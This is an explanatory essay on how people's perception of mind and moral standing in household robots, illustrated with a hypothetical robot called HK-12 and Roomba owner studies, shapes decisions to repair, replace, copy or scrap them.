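# Replacing, Sacrificing and Scrapping Robots: How People's Moral Attitudes Affect the Decision

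## What moral standing means for a robot

People who own robots or work beside them sometimes come to feel that a robot can be wronged, as a person or an animal can, and this may change how they treat it. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) named three cases in which this feeling would matter: replacing an old robot with a new one, sacrificing a robot to keep humans safe, and scrapping a robot that has become waste. They predicted that people who attribute moral standing to robots will treat them differently from other industrial products, with significant economic and legal effects.

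They did not say what the effects would be, but one might be on household spending. People might pay to repair a robot even when a new one would cost less, whereas they would usually replace a dishwasher. Their prediction comes from the introduction to their paper. It remains a hypothesis because their experiment tested a narrower question, whether people who imagine repairing a robot credit it with more feeling.

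Owners mostly decide whether to replace a robot, although a manufacturer limits their choice when it stops selling parts or updating the software. The decision to sacrifice a robot falls to whoever is present in an emergency, such as a firefighter or a driver, and to the commander or employer who routinely sends robots into danger. Owners usually decide when to scrap a robot too, unless a manufacturer forces them to by shutting down a service the robot needs. Lawmakers seldom decide about a particular robot, but they determine what everyone else may do.

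### Standing, and three questions about one robot

Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, for example, an animal has standing if there is at least some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A car has no moral standing, so someone who smashes a neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour. According to *Moral status*, this is because cars, like paintings, have no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for them.

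Some philosophers think moral standing can come in degrees, with most human beings having the highest. Even the highest degree may not protect someone when a very large number of lives are at stake. So a person can grant a robot some standing without considering it equal to a human being or believing that it must never be switched off.

The housework robot that Tanibe and colleagues invented for their experiment shows how confusing the term "moral standing" can be. HK-12 looks humanlike, cleans, does the washing and plays with the children, and the family that owns it finds it precious. After a few years it stops doing housework and only moves its hands and arms aimlessly. Would it be wrong to throw it away?

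Someone who asks about a robot's moral standing may want to know what the people involved feel. Even people in the same house will probably differ in their moral attitudes, meaning what they believe or feel they owe the robot. A child may be distraught while a visiting technician sees a faulty controller. UNC's *Dr. Kurt Gray The Mind Club* (2015) describes the same split over dogs, where the owner sees a rich mental life and the neighbour may see only a biological system that turns kibble into waste. Researchers can measure these attitudes with a questionnaire.

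A questionnaire cannot establish what the family owes HK-12. Whether or not they feel guilty, they do the robot no wrong by scrapping it if it has no feelings or interests, but they might wrong it if it can suffer. A strong case for keeping the robot is also a poor guide to what they owe it. Breaking a robot that a child loves is worse than breaking an identical one in a warehouse, but only because of what happens to the child.

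Mamak (2021) points out in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* that robots, like pets and farm animals, are someone's property. In law they are therefore objects and do not hold rights as legal persons do. The family may scrap HK-12, but a burglar who smashes it has damaged their belongings. Legal protection can also fall short of moral standing or exceed it. A farmer may lawfully kill an animal and still face punishment for cruelty to it, while corporations hold legal rights although hardly anyone supposes that they feel pain.

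Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, similarly distinguishes whether a robot can or should be an object of moral concern from whether people perceive it as one. The 2017 prediction depends only on the perception. If enough owners believe that discarding a robot would wrong it, they will act on that belief, and manufacturers and legislators will have to deal with their behaviour even if the belief is false.

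### Mind perception

Psychologists trace much of this belief to mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to something. Tanibe and colleagues built on *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, in which Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters. These included a frog, a family dog, a baby, several adults, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling sounds. Each survey repeated a single question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. The team analysed 2,399 completed surveys covering eighteen mental capacities.

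They then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters, and found two groups. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, remember and control oneself, covered the other seven and accounted for 8 per cent. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

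Experience and agency matter here because they were linked to different moral judgments. Respondents also said which character they would find it more painful to harm, and their answers correlated strongly with perceived experience (0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match) and weakly with perceived agency (0.26). The pattern reversed when they were asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, with correlations of 0.82 for agency and 0.22 for experience. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived experience is linked to rights and perceived agency to responsibility. By this reasoning, people would blame a robot that seems clever but unfeeling when things go wrong, but would give it little protection when its owner no longer wants it.

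The word "rights" needs caution, because respondents were asked how painful they would find it to do harm. Tanibe and colleagues objected that this measures reluctance and leaves unclear what it would mean to harm something that cannot feel pain. The correlations also rest on thirteen characters, only one of them a robot. One result also complicates the division. When respondents imagined an event that would wipe out all trace of two characters and chose which one to save, their choices correlated with both dimensions. Perceived competence, as well as perceived feeling, may therefore matter when people decide what to rescue.

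Psychologists also disagree about whether perceived mental life has two dimensions, experience and agency. An abstract that Bownds (2017) reproduced on a blog reports four studies that consistently found three components, which the researchers called body, heart and mind, each mixing aspects of experience and agency. But Tanibe and colleagues found the original two dimensions when they asked 129 people about HK-12. Those two are good enough for sorting the evidence on robots, as long as they aren't taken as a description of what minds contain.

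Perceiving a mind is different from detecting one. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) note that people differ greatly in the mind they perceive in the same entity, and that their perceptions can contradict the biological evidence.

### What would give a robot standing

Philosophers disagree about what could make the family's feeling about HK-12 correct. The most familiar answer is that it depends on the robot's own properties. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 academic items and found that writers appeal most often to sentience (the capacity for good and bad experiences) or consciousness, while others propose autonomy, rationality or other properties. The choice tends to follow one's wider moral theory. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza note that a Kantian would care most about rational capacities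 and a utilitarian about pleasure and pain. This approach is hard to apply because people do not agree on which property matters, and even if they settled on sentience, they would still have to find out whether HK-12's arms flail because of distress or a motor fault.

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, tries to overcome that obstacle with a view he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot performs roughly like a being that most people agree has significant moral standing, it is right to give the robot the same standing, and that robots can reach this equivalence. He allows that sentience may be what ultimately matters, but says that behaviour is our evidence for it. We have no direct access to anyone's inner states and already rely on behaviour to judge that other people and animals feel pain, so he thinks we should make the same inference about a robot that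 consistently behaves as if in pain. We might then have a duty not to erase its memories or switch it off without an overriding moral reason.

Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, replies that having good grounds to believe something does not make it true, and that a manufacturer may design a robot to make us believe it has standing. This seems a serious problem for Danaher, because the behaviour he wants to count as evidence may, unlike a dog's whimper, have been designed to help sell the robot.

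A Kantian can consider how people should treat a robot without deciding whether it has an inner life. Kant thought that a man who has a working dog shot once it can no longer work breaches no duty to the dog but, in the passage that Mamak quotes, "damages the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs in his dealings with people. His duty concerning the dog is indirect because he owes it to human beings. The case closely resembles scrapping a robot that no longer works. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, explored whether the emotions people project onto robotic companions could lead to limited legal protection modelled on animal abuse laws. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, reports that Darling quoted Kant in a later talk and noted that some states investigate possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in a household.

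The argument assumes that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to one another, a link that Coghlan, Vetere and colleagues (2019) call controversial and underexplored. Darling herself told the MIT Alumni Association that we do not know whether this is true. Even if the link is real, it gives HK-12 no moral standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasons to treat a being as if it had standing, for the sake of others, do not amount to its having standing. The family would owe it to their children, for example, to dispose of the robot decently.

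Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think it is a mistake to start from a robot's inner properties when deciding its moral standing. Coeckelbergh's *Towards a social-relational approach* proposes relying on how a robot appears to us within a concrete relation and the social structures around it, rather than on certain knowledge of what it is. Gunkel's *Robot rights* also rejects the assumption that a thing's intrinsic properties determine its moral worth. On this view, the years HK-12 spent playing with the children could themselves ground its standing. Müller objects that he likes nice pencils and expects others to treat them with respect, so if feeling responsible for a thing gives it standing, his pencils have it. The objection still holds if a whole society worships pencils. The same principle would also let a society strip standing from anyone it chose not to care about, which is a far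 worse result than respecting pencils. Müller concedes that our tendency to empathise with things deserves to be taken seriously, and suggests that it gives them a "derived" status.

The remaining proposal comes from environmental ethics. Some environmental philosophers extend moral concern beyond humans and animals to trees, species and ecosystems. According to Mamak, Gellers includes technological artefacts among the elements of nature whose harmony matters, and draws on non-Western and indigenous worldviews in which the distinction between living and non-living things is less important. Mamak warns that environmental ethics has several versions, and that the human-centred ones do not include robots in this way. Even if one accepts the wider version, it is hard to see why it would favour HK-12 over a toaster, since both are artefacts.

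### The robots people have

These questions are more pressing because robots are common. Writing in 2021, Harris and Anthis mention robots that manufacture goods, care for the elderly and manage homes. There was no finding on whether any robot can feel. Harris and Anthis found broad agreement among scholars that at least some artificial beings might one day deserve moral consideration, and perhaps already did. Müller took the standard view to be that robots lacked the necessary properties, especially sentience, and saw no reason to treat robot rights as an issue yet. Both assessments are now five years old and do not cover machines that companies have built since. A newer robot's more fluent behaviour would settle the question only for someone who already accepted Danaher's argument.

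Müller raises another doubt that bears directly on replacing and scrapping robots. He argues that in real AI systems there is typically no individual that could have moral standing. Mamak asks whether a robot is "dead" if its body is destroyed while all its data survive online. Suppose HK-12's memories are stored on the manufacturer's servers and the family owns only the body. Anyone judging whether the family wrongs HK-12 by throwing the body away would first have to decide whether HK-12 is the body or the memories.

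## Finding out how much moral standing people give a robot

A family that cannot decide what it owes HK-12 can still find out what each member believes they owe it. A psychologist, a manufacturer or a care home about to retire a robot can use much the same method. They choose whom to ask, measure how much mind those people perceive in the robot, ask what rights it should have and which ways of treating it would be wrong, and then watch what people do. No single step is enough, because someone may doubt that a robot feels anything and still refuse to throw it away.

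### Whom to ask

The result can depend largely on who is asked. Harris and Anthis found five papers reporting surveys on whether artificial entities might one day warrant moral consideration, and agreement ranged from 9.4 to 70 per cent. The questions differed in wording, and the respondents came from different countries and included students, online participants and members of the World Transhumanist Association. A care home would learn little about its own robot from an average of such surveys. It would do better to ask the residents and staff who deal with the robot, and some people who don't, for comparison.

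Children's answers need to be treated separately from adults' because children think a robot can be hurt much more. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy who pushes "Drew" to the ground or calls him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. On a scale from 0 (not hurt) to 3 (hurt a lot), the children gave the robot 2.40, the boy 2.78 and the bear 2.04. The 156 adults who judged the same stories gave the boy 2.27 but the robot only 0.76, about the same as the bear. The adults also thought the robot had almost no capacity for experience (0.34 out of 3, against the children's 1.75).

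The change seems to happen gradually. In another experiment, with 148 children aged five to ten, older children found it more acceptable to mistreat the robot. Children who denied that a target could feel also tended to find mistreating it more acceptable. Neuroscience News reports a similar trend in a study by Teresa Flanagan, who asked 127 children aged four to eleven about an Alexa voice assistant and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The children thought neither deserved to be yelled at or harmed, but the older ones felt this less strongly.

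Reinecke and colleagues compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up, so today's five-year-olds may keep more of their belief than today's adults have. Some five-year-olds may also have been playing along, since the younger children attributed a surprising amount of mental life to a rock.

### What to ask, and what to watch

To measure perceived mind, researchers usually ask people to rate the robot from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (very capable) on each of the eighteen capacities that Gray and colleagues used. They average the answers into one score for experience and another for agency. These scores don't measure moral concern, since, as Reinecke and colleagues point out, someone can accept that a thing suffers without caring morally that it does. Most adults also answer near the bottom of the experience scale, so a rise from 2 to 3 means only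 that they are less sure the robot can't feel.

Questions about rights come closer to measuring moral standing. Tanibe and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that HK-12 should be treated with compassion, protected from harm and treated equally to humans, and that it would be morally wrong to harm it or throw it away. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, which justifies averaging the five ratings. But a respondent might want to protect HK-12 only because it is expensive or because the children love it. Asking people for their reasons partly solves this problem. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 20 people why they thought it more wrong to harm certain artificial beings, and almost half cited reasons such as features that made the beings seem more human. Ladak and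 colleagues also recommend a fuller measure, the moral standing scale developed by the psychologist Jared Piazza and colleagues.

General statements about harm don't specify which acts count as harm. For *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks showed each of 442 US residents a video of one of three robots, all called Ray. One looked human, one resembled a spider and one was a stationary machine with a single eye. Participants then wrote short stories in which a person treated Ray well or badly in a specified way, for instance with care, loyalty or betrayal. In the stories about harm, physical attacks came up 131 times, verbal attacks 54 times and treating Ray as an object 51 times. The physical attacks included throwing Ray into the trash, and the objectifying acts included selling its parts for scrap metal.

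Replacement appeared in the stories too. One loyal owner "would not want to trade Ray for another robot", while some disloyal owners abandoned Ray or replaced it with a better model. The most common form of loyalty was regular maintenance. A questionnaire about a household robot should therefore name acts from these stories, such as discarding the robot while it still works, stripping it for parts or leaving a fault unrepaired. The stories can't be used to estimate how many people think these acts are wrong, because Banks asked for examples of good and bad treatment and left out answers that rejected the premise altogether.

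People may not do what they say they would, particularly when they have to give something up. Reinecke and colleagues gave 151 children four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or give away to a human, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. The children did not give the robot significantly fewer tokens than the human, and they gave more to targets they thought had more mental life. However, some children gave tokens to the rock, and all of the children decided in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous.

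Researchers have watched for hesitation in adults, for example before they switch a robot off. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, cite an experiment in which people hesitated more to hit a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading a story about its preferences and experiences. Hesitation alone could reflect reluctance to break someone else's equipment, but that reluctance should be the same with or without the story, so comparing the two conditions is more informative.

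### Repairing HK-12

The experiment by Tanibe and colleagues included every step except observing behaviour. They sent a survey link to their own acquaintances and those of five undergraduate assistants. Of the 186 people who responded, 129 finished the survey and passed the checks on attention and honesty, and half of those were 20 or younger. Each read in Japanese that the robot HK-12 had broken down at a relative's home, followed by one of four endings. In two endings, "you" either worried about HK-12 and repaired it with a screwdriver or simply moved it to the next room. In the other two, the relative did these things while "you" only watched. About 32 people read each ending.

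Tanibe and colleagues predicted that people would see a repaired robot as more capable of feeling pleasure and would therefore be more protective of it. Perceived capacity for pleasure rose among participants who imagined doing the repair themselves (p = .004), but the repair had no detectable effect among observers (p = .872).

People who imagined repairing HK-12 also gave it more moral rights than those who imagined moving it (p = .039), and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked (p = .031). Neither difference appeared among observers. All these comparisons control for psychopathy, a trait marked by callousness towards others. People who scored higher on it attributed less pleasure and fewer rights to HK-12.

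Some results were marginal, meaning they just missed the usual significance threshold of .05. When the researchers averaged all eleven experience capacities, the effect among people who imagined acting weakened to p = .087, so the clear finding concerns pleasure, not feeling in general. The test of whether repairing raised moral rights more for actors than for observers gave p = .071. That test is needed because a significant effect in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ. The evidence that people must imagine doing the repair themselves is stronger for perceived pleasure (p = .035) and for throwing HK-12 away (p = .010).

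Reading that HK-12 was repaired did not make people more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Their average reluctance was above 5 on a scale with a maximum of 6, whichever ending they had read, so it had little room to rise. Most people would probably hesitate to swing a bat at anything in a relative's house. Investigators who want to detect a change in attitude should therefore ask about acts that people might consider, such as throwing the robot away.

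Tanibe and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether perceived pleasure explained the other changes. This analysis estimates how much of the repair's effect on an attitude occurs through perceived pleasure. Among people who imagined acting, the estimated effect through pleasure was above zero for both moral rights (95 per cent interval 0.092 to 0.659) and reluctance to throw HK-12 away (0.097 to 0.862). Perceived pleasure completely accounted for the repair's effect on both. The analysis found no effect through pleasure among observers.

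The analysis is consistent with the idea that helping a robot makes people perceive pleasure in it, which makes them protective of it. It does not prove that order of events, because the researchers assigned the repair at random but could not assign perceived pleasure. Someone who grew fond of HK-12 while imagining the repair might have given higher ratings on every question.

The endings also differed in more than whether the reader helped the robot. The repair ending mentioned worry and presumably left HK-12 working, while the other left it waving its arms in the next room. Observers read about the same worry and repair without changing their view, so neither can be enough on its own to change it. But being told that "you" were worried may have influenced participants as much as imagining the repair did. Nobody in the experiment touched a robot, and a sample of mostly young acquaintances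 is a weak basis for predicting what owners in general will do.

### Harming a robot

The repair story was a counterpart to earlier experiments on cruelty. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) reported four experiments in which people attributed more mind to a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse when someone intentionally harmed it. Ward summarized the finding as "morality creates minds" in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*. The robot, George, could detect and show emotions. In one version of its story, its caretaker, Dr Richardson, keeps stabbing a scalpel into its sensors because he envies its creator. In the other, he regularly re-oils its circuits.

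The proposed mechanism is called dyadic completion. On this theory, people understand a moral act as involving an agent who intends it and a patient who feels it. Stabbing George looks wrong, and a wrong seems to need a victim, so readers infer that George feels pain. Tanibe and colleagues asked about pleasure because they reasoned that a kind act should need a beneficiary in the same way. Ward and colleagues regard the inference as a mistake, since the act gives no evidence that its target can feel anything.

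In a fifth experiment, however, seeing someone mistreat a conscious victim led people to attribute less mind to that victim. If people come to think of robots as conscious, they might therefore see less mind in a robot that is mistreated, and the sympathy that George attracts today might not last.

Wieringa and colleagues repeated the George experiment with 429 people and then, after revising the story, with 677. People again thought George more able to feel pain when it was harmed, though the effect was much smaller than in the original. In the larger experiment, agreement that the emotional George could feel pain averaged 2.73 out of 7 when Dr Richardson stabbed it and 2.14 when he did not. For a George without emotional abilities, the averages were 1.57 and 1.34. Most readers still disagreed that George could feel pain, and its emotional abilities affected their answers more than the stabbing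 did.

The evidence was weaker for the wider claim that harm leads people to attribute a mind to the victim. George's overall mind score was no higher after harm in either experiment. Harm seemed to raise the score indirectly, by increasing the pain readers perceived, but also to lower it directly, so the two effects cancelled out. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that readers may react automatically to a victim and then, on reflection, deny it a mind to justify what happened. Their data cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

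In a different experiment, *Seeing the mind of robots*, Kuster and Swiderska (2020) showed 253 people images of robotic or human avatars and varied both the damage and the intention behind it. Visible harm led people to attribute more mind to the avatars, whereas good or bad intentions did not. This raises doubts about dyadic completion, because the theory requires an agent with intentions. Perhaps a torn arm suggests pain whether or not anyone meant to tear it. If so, a robot that breaks down in front of its owner could attract sympathy before anyone has helped or harmed it.

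### Which robots people care about

The difference between the two Georges suggests that design matters a great deal. To compare features, Ladak and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people choose between products whose features vary at random. They showed 1,163 US residents thirteen pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a being.

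| Feature of the artificial being | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | Not at all | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | +17.6 |
| Human-like body | No body | +15.9 |
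| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | +12.2 |
| Communicates in human language to a great extent | Not at all | +11.3 |
| Acts autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | +10.6 |
| Runs a complex program to a great extent | Not at all | +9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | +8.4 |
| Robot-like body | No body | +6.6 |
| Exists to work for a business | Social companionship | −9.9 |
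| Exists for entertainment | Social companionship | −11.5 |

Four of the five strongest features concern how well the being treats people. Trying to avoid damage looks like the most direct sign that something can suffer, yet it had only about half as much effect as acting on moral judgments. This is hard to reconcile with Gray and colleagues' finding that people are more reluctant to harm a being the more experience they perceive in it. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see artificial intelligence as a threat and give it moral consideration only if it means well. By that reasoning, HK-12, a humanlike robot that plays with the children, would get far more protection than an equally complex industrial arm.

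These percentages describe preferences between two beings. Participants who thought it acceptable to harm both still had to pick one, so a 22-point gain for emotional expression does not mean that 22 per cent more people would object to harming an expressive robot. The choices were also hypothetical, and some participants may have been comparing the acts they pictured, such as kicking a robot and deleting a program.

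### One owner's answers before and after a repair

Suppose Aya's HK-12 breaks down. She rates each of the five statements about rights from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), repairs the robot the next day, and rates them again a week later.

| Statement about HK-12 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It should be treated with compassion | 3 | 4 |
| It should be protected from harm | 4 | 4 |
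| It should be treated equally to humans | 1 | 1 |
| It is morally wrong to harm it | 3 | 4 |
| It is morally wrong to throw it away | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Her average rises by 0.8, from fairly clear disagreement to close to neutral (the midpoint of the scale is 3.5). The separate answers are more useful than the average. Half of the increase comes from the statement about throwing HK-12 away, which she disagreed with before and now mildly agrees with. She is as sure as before that HK-12 is not the equal of a human. For someone planning a trade-in offer, the answer about throwing it away is the most relevant.

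The scores do not show that the repair changed her mind. HK-12 is doing the washing again, so she has a reason to value it whatever she thinks of its feelings. She may also want to believe that the evening she spent repairing it was worthwhile, or she may have thought more about the questions. Suppose her neighbour Ben has the same robot with the same fault, leaves it unrepaired for the week, and goes from 2.6 to 3.0. Then at least some of Aya's increase might have happened without the repair. The 0.4 difference between their increases could still be chance, since it comes from only two people. To attribute it to the repair, a researcher would need to study many owners and choose at random whose robots were repaired first.

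Aya's answers also do not show how much she would pay to keep HK-12, or whether she would keep it once a better model went on sale. They are not evidence about HK-12's inner life either. If the fault was a loose connector, nothing inside the robot changed except that connector.

### When attitudes and the likely facts diverge

People may care deeply about a robot that almost certainly feels nothing, and whoever decides its future should still take their distress into account. If a robot can suffer, low scores on the rights statements would not excuse ignoring its suffering. Evidence about what a robot can feel has to come from studying how it works and behaves.

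Ladak and colleagues report Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument that an AI system should evoke reactions that reflect its true moral status. Designing robots this way could help prevent both errors. A robot that mattered for its own sake might have a human-like body and express emotions, so that people would recognise what they owed it. A robot that did not matter for its own sake should lack features that lead people to waste resources on it. Ladak and colleagues add that users can become distressed when they feel obligations to an AI. Their experiment gives designers a rough idea of which features to change, and emotional expression would be an obvious one to start with.

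The proposal requires a designer to know the robot's true moral status first, and Wieringa and colleagues note critics' point that nobody could establish this for certain. The objection is serious in uncertain cases, where designers most need guidance. It is weaker for a simple vacuum cleaner, since there is no plausible reason to think it feels anything. In that case, the proposal usefully advises designers not to make the robot whimper when it hits a wall.

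Even then, removing expressive features has drawbacks. Ladak and colleagues note that human-like bodies and considerate behaviour can make robots easier to deal with and might discourage people from abusing them, although other research has linked human-likeness to more abuse. A designer also cannot make one robot that suits everybody's reactions. The children in Reinecke and colleagues' first experiment thought that a push or an insult would hurt a toy bear, so a household robot might have to be less appealing than a teddy bear to leave a five-year-old unmoved.

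## Repairing or replacing a robot

Aya would now rather not throw HK-12 away. If it breaks down again and a technician quotes a high price for the repair, she will find out what she would give up to keep it as she weighs her moral attitude towards it against her budget and the appeal of a newer model.

She should first ask whether the robot is safe. HK-12's aimless movements may look pitiable, but a heavy arm swinging near small children could injure one. If nobody can fix the fault, the family must stop using the robot, however fond of it they are. They can still keep it in a cupboard, switched off.

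She then needs to know whether anyone can repair it, for how much, and how long the repair will last. The manufacturer may already have made the choice for her. AskWoody's *Patch Lady* describes how iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, replaced one faulty machine. The company told the owner to reset the old robot, move its battery into the new one and send the defective parts back, so the owner could not keep the old robot.

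If a repair is possible, Aya can compare the mended robot with a new one, which might be quieter, use less electricity or cope better with stairs. She has to weigh these advantages against what she would lose with HK-12. Household habits often survive a replacement. In *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) quote an owner whose children put their toys away at night because the Roomba would clean early in the morning. Any robot on the same schedule would have that effect. Stored memory, such as a map of the rooms, survives only if someone can copy it. Even then, Aya would lose the particular machine, with its dents and its years in the house.

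### Thinking of a product as alive

Owners who think of a product as alive may stop paying attention to how well it works. The best evidence for this concerns cars. In *Use does not wear ragged the fabric of friendship*, Chandler and Schwarz (2010) asked 92 students how likely they were to replace their car before leaving college, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). Beforehand, one group rated the car's personality on five scales, such as anxious to calm, another rated mechanical features, such as shaky to smooth, and a control group rated nothing.

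The students who had rated their car's personality were less inclined to replace it. They averaged 2.23, against 3.14 for those who had rated its mechanics and 3.15 for the control group. They did not describe their cars more favourably than the others did, so liking the car more probably does not fully explain the difference.

Students who hadn't rated their car's personality were more eager to replace the car if they described it in worse terms. More surprisingly, among those who had rated its personality, the description didn't predict how eager they were to replace it. Chandler and Schwarz compare this to friendship, since people don't usually drop a friend for getting old and cranky.

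The researchers repeated the experiment with 127 students and found much the same gap. Students who had rated the car's personality were less willing to replace it (2.83) than the other two groups (3.84 and 3.82). This time the researchers also gave each student's car colour a warm name, such as "summer blue", or a cold one, such as "blizzard blue", as part of a supposed memory test. The students who had rated the car's personality ignored its faults, but they were less willing to replace a car with a warm colour name (2.23) than one with a cold name (3.48). The names made no significant difference to the other students.

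These results call for caution. The personality questions accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Chandler and Schwarz recorded intentions rather than purchases, and many students could not have afforded a new car. Their manuscript reports identical standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) for the two experiments, which is probably a copying error and makes the second set of averages harder to check. People can also describe a car as calm without believing that selling it would wrong it. The experiments therefore show an effect of anthropomorphism, whereas the 2017 prediction was about moral standing.

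Even so, five questions changed how people thought about an ordinary car. A robot that talks and plays with the children prompts such thoughts every day. Chandler and Schwarz expected owners who were attached to their possessions to maintain them better and so make them last longer, but warned that these owners might also spend more on upkeep than makes economic sense. If many owners kept their machines longer, manufacturers would sell fewer new ones.

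Repairing a robot may make its owner more reluctant to throw it away. Imagined repairs had this effect in the HK-12 experiment. If real repairs do too, each one makes the next harder to refuse, even as the robot gets older and less reliable. Nobody seems to have followed owners through a series of repairs to test this.

### Owners of robot vacuum cleaners

Sung and colleagues studied people who owned real robots. They read 760 messages on a Roomba forum, found signs of attachment in 188, and then interviewed 30 enthusiasts by telephone or email. Twenty-one had named their robot, and three listed it as a household member, with its name and age. Eighteen felt their Roomba had intentions, feelings and unique characteristics.

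Some owners grieved when they sent their robot away for repair and described it as "dead, sick, or hospitalized". One household had "real reservation" about exchanging a Roomba called Spot for a different unit, but sent Spot back because it had to. Similarly, some soldiers want their own robot back from the workshop.

It isn't obvious what they lost with Spot. Another owner called one of his Roombas "crazy" and said the other was "refined" and knew what it was doing, although he was aware that both ran the same or similar software. A Roomba moves partly at random to cover the whole floor, and owners read personality into how it bumps into walls or misses part of the floor. They would soon read as much into a replacement of the same model, but it wouldn't be the robot they remember from its first weeks in the house.

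Attachment can also make people buy more robots. One woman's early Roomba did not last long, but she kept buying replacements. Her behaviour is explained by Chandler and Schwarz's distinction between loyalty to a particular object, which discourages replacement, and loyalty to a brand, which encourages the owner to swap one unit for another. A manufacturer would prefer brand loyalty, but may not be able to tell from an owner's affection which kind of loyalty the owner has.

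Owners also put considerable effort into their robots. Most spent about 15 minutes cleaning the machine nearly every time they used it, and 27 of the 30 had changed their homes to suit it. One had bought a refrigerator with enough space underneath for the Roomba to pass. These efforts show the owners' enthusiasm, but they are not reasons to keep an old Roomba, since a new one would benefit from the same changes to the home.

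Sung and colleagues deliberately interviewed people who had expressed strong ties to their robots, so the interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Even on the forum, three-quarters of the messages contained no sign of attachment. The interviewees had also owned their Roombas for only ten months on average, so few can have had to decide whether to repair or replace a robot that had worn out with age.

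### Copying the memory into a new body

Suppose the manufacturer offers to copy HK-12's memory into a new body of the same model. The new robot would know the rooms, the washing routine and the children's names. It might need a little retraining, because no two bodies are alike. For a family that values HK-12 only for its work, the new robot would be as good as a repaired one, and perhaps better.

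A family that values HK-12 as a companion might not accept the new robot as the same one. Researchers have examined this question by moving an artificial character between bodies, such as from a robotic pet to a phone. *Migratable AI* (2020) draws on group discussions which suggested that the new body should keep the character's personality and its history with the user. A companion paper, also called *Migratable AI* (2020), cites work on visual cues, such as giving both bodies the same hat, glasses or colour scheme. Such cues may help users recognise HK-12 in a new body, but they could still miss the old one.

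*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people may judge the same robot differently depending on whether they think it is the old one repaired, the old one moved to another body, or a copy made after the old one ended. If this is right, the wording of the manufacturer's offer could affect whether Aya accepts it. "We will move HK-12 into a new body" sounds kinder than "we will copy its files and recycle the rest", though a technician might do the same work in both cases.

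The paper also points out that a replacement cannot affect someone who doesn't know about it and sees no difference. A repair shop could therefore spare Aya's feelings by secretly returning a new robot with the old memory. She would be content, but the shop would have deceived her about whether she still had her original robot, which is what she had paid it to preserve. Anyone who offers to copy a robot should tell the owner that the new one is a copy.

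The technician could also copy the memory but leave the old robot running. Two machines would then greet the children by name, though only one would have been in the house for years. They cannot both be the single robot the family used to have, and most people would probably pick the old one. If so, a perfect copy of the memory is not enough to make the new machine HK-12, and switching the old one off afterwards does not change what the copy is. Someone who thinks of HK-12 as a pattern of memories and behaviour would reply that the pattern now exists twice, as a novel does when a printer makes another copy.

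If a robot has no feelings or interests, the disagreement is only about what the family cares about, and they can settle it by asking whether they would miss the old body. The disagreement would be much more serious if the robot had moral standing, because erasing the original might end one being's existence and start another's.

### Building robots so that nobody owes them anything

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that manufacturers should prevent such dilemmas. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she explains that by "slaves" she means servants that people own, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. People decide what goals a robot has and whether it minds failing to reach them. A robot would therefore suffer only if someone built it to, and she doubts that anyone could.

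She worries that people who spend time and money on a robot have less left for friends, family or anything else, and she thinks that humans have only a limited capacity for social relationships. She accepts that some attachments to robots may do good, for instance when the owner is otherwise isolated. In general, though, she wants owners to spend on a robot what is appropriate to its utility, "but not much more".

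She thinks builders are obliged to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. A robot's brain should be backed up continuously elsewhere, and its body should be mass-produced and easy to exchange, so that the robot is "utterly replaceable". If its body is destroyed, the robot can return to work as soon as the owner gets a new body. Builders should also avoid humanlike bodies where they can and let owners see the program as well as the friendly interface. She does not object to people naming or petting their robots.

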